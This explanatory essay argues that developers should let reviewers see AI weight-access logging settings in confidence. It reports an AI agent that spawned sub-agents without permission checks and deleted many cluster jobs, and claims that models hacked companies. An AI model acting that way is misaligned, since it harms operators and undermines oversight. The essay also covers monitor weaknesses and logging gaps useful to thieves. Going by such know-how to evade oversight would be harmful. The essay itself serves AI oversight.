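METR (2026) reviewed five redactions in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had labelled four of them as protecting intellectual property, and METR found those labels appropriate, though one passage was commercially sensitive rather than intellectual property. METR thought the fifth label, "public safety reasons", should also mention operational security. It also considered whether any redaction was relevant to its disagreements with the report. A reviewer could likewise read the exemptions in a developer's log settings in private and state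 publicly whether any of them undermines the developer's claim.

### Reasons for showing a reviewer the settings

The argument for letting a reviewer see the settings is based on the ways logs fail. Two incidents in ai.rud.is's summary of the August report illustrate this, although neither involved reads of weights.

From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic ran all traffic from its human feedback vendors without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. About 50,000 people had access, and the traffic totaled about 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off logging of the exchanges they would have flagged. Anyone looking for flagged exchanges from those vendors would have found none and might have been reassured. A reviewer who asked for the setting and its history could have found the fault without reading any exchanges.

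In the other incident, an Anthropic employee whose AI use wasn't logged gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started further agents without the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes that agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. The company found out because the jobs had disappeared, but a theft of weights might not leave a sign like that.

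In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), members of the US Congress complained that Anthropic hadn't released the logs of three incidents in which, they wrote, its models had hacked companies without Anthropic's knowledge. Raw logs are a much bigger request than logging settings. A month's read log for a busy model could have more than a billion entries, with account names and network addresses throughout, while the settings that determine what it records might fit on a few pages.

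The two sides disagree less than the redactions suggest. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that developers describe their security publicly at a high level and share details with a designated agency on request. Anthropic already publishes a framework, under a California law on catastrophic risk, that covers how it protects weights. It also gives every full-time employee the unredacted roadmap, so the redactions do little to keep those plans from an insider. In the roadmap, Anthropic promises a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments can support deeper access for independent evaluators.

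According to ai.rud.is, a METR employee spent three weeks in February and March 2026 attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI use and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. The public report leaves out the known ways to disable the system.

Sorting log details by their value to a thief would resolve much of the dispute:

| Detail | Value to a reviewer | Value to a thief | Who could reasonably see it |
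|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a read log covers all stored copies of the weights | High | Low if it does, high if it doesn't | The public, once coverage is complete |
| The date the log began | High | Low | The public |
| Event selectors, exempt accounts and diagnostic settings | High | High | A reviewer, in confidence |
| The history of those settings | High | Moderate, since it could reveal habits | A reviewer, in confidence |
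| The rules that trigger an alert | Low for a claim about recording reads | High | The developer's security staff |

A developer that logs every read from its stored copies of the weights would help a thief very little by saying so, and might deter some thieves. Disclosure is dangerous mainly for a developer with gaps in its logging. Silence is therefore some evidence of gaps, but it is weak because companies also keep quiet out of habit, on legal advice, or because nobody has asked them a precise enough question.
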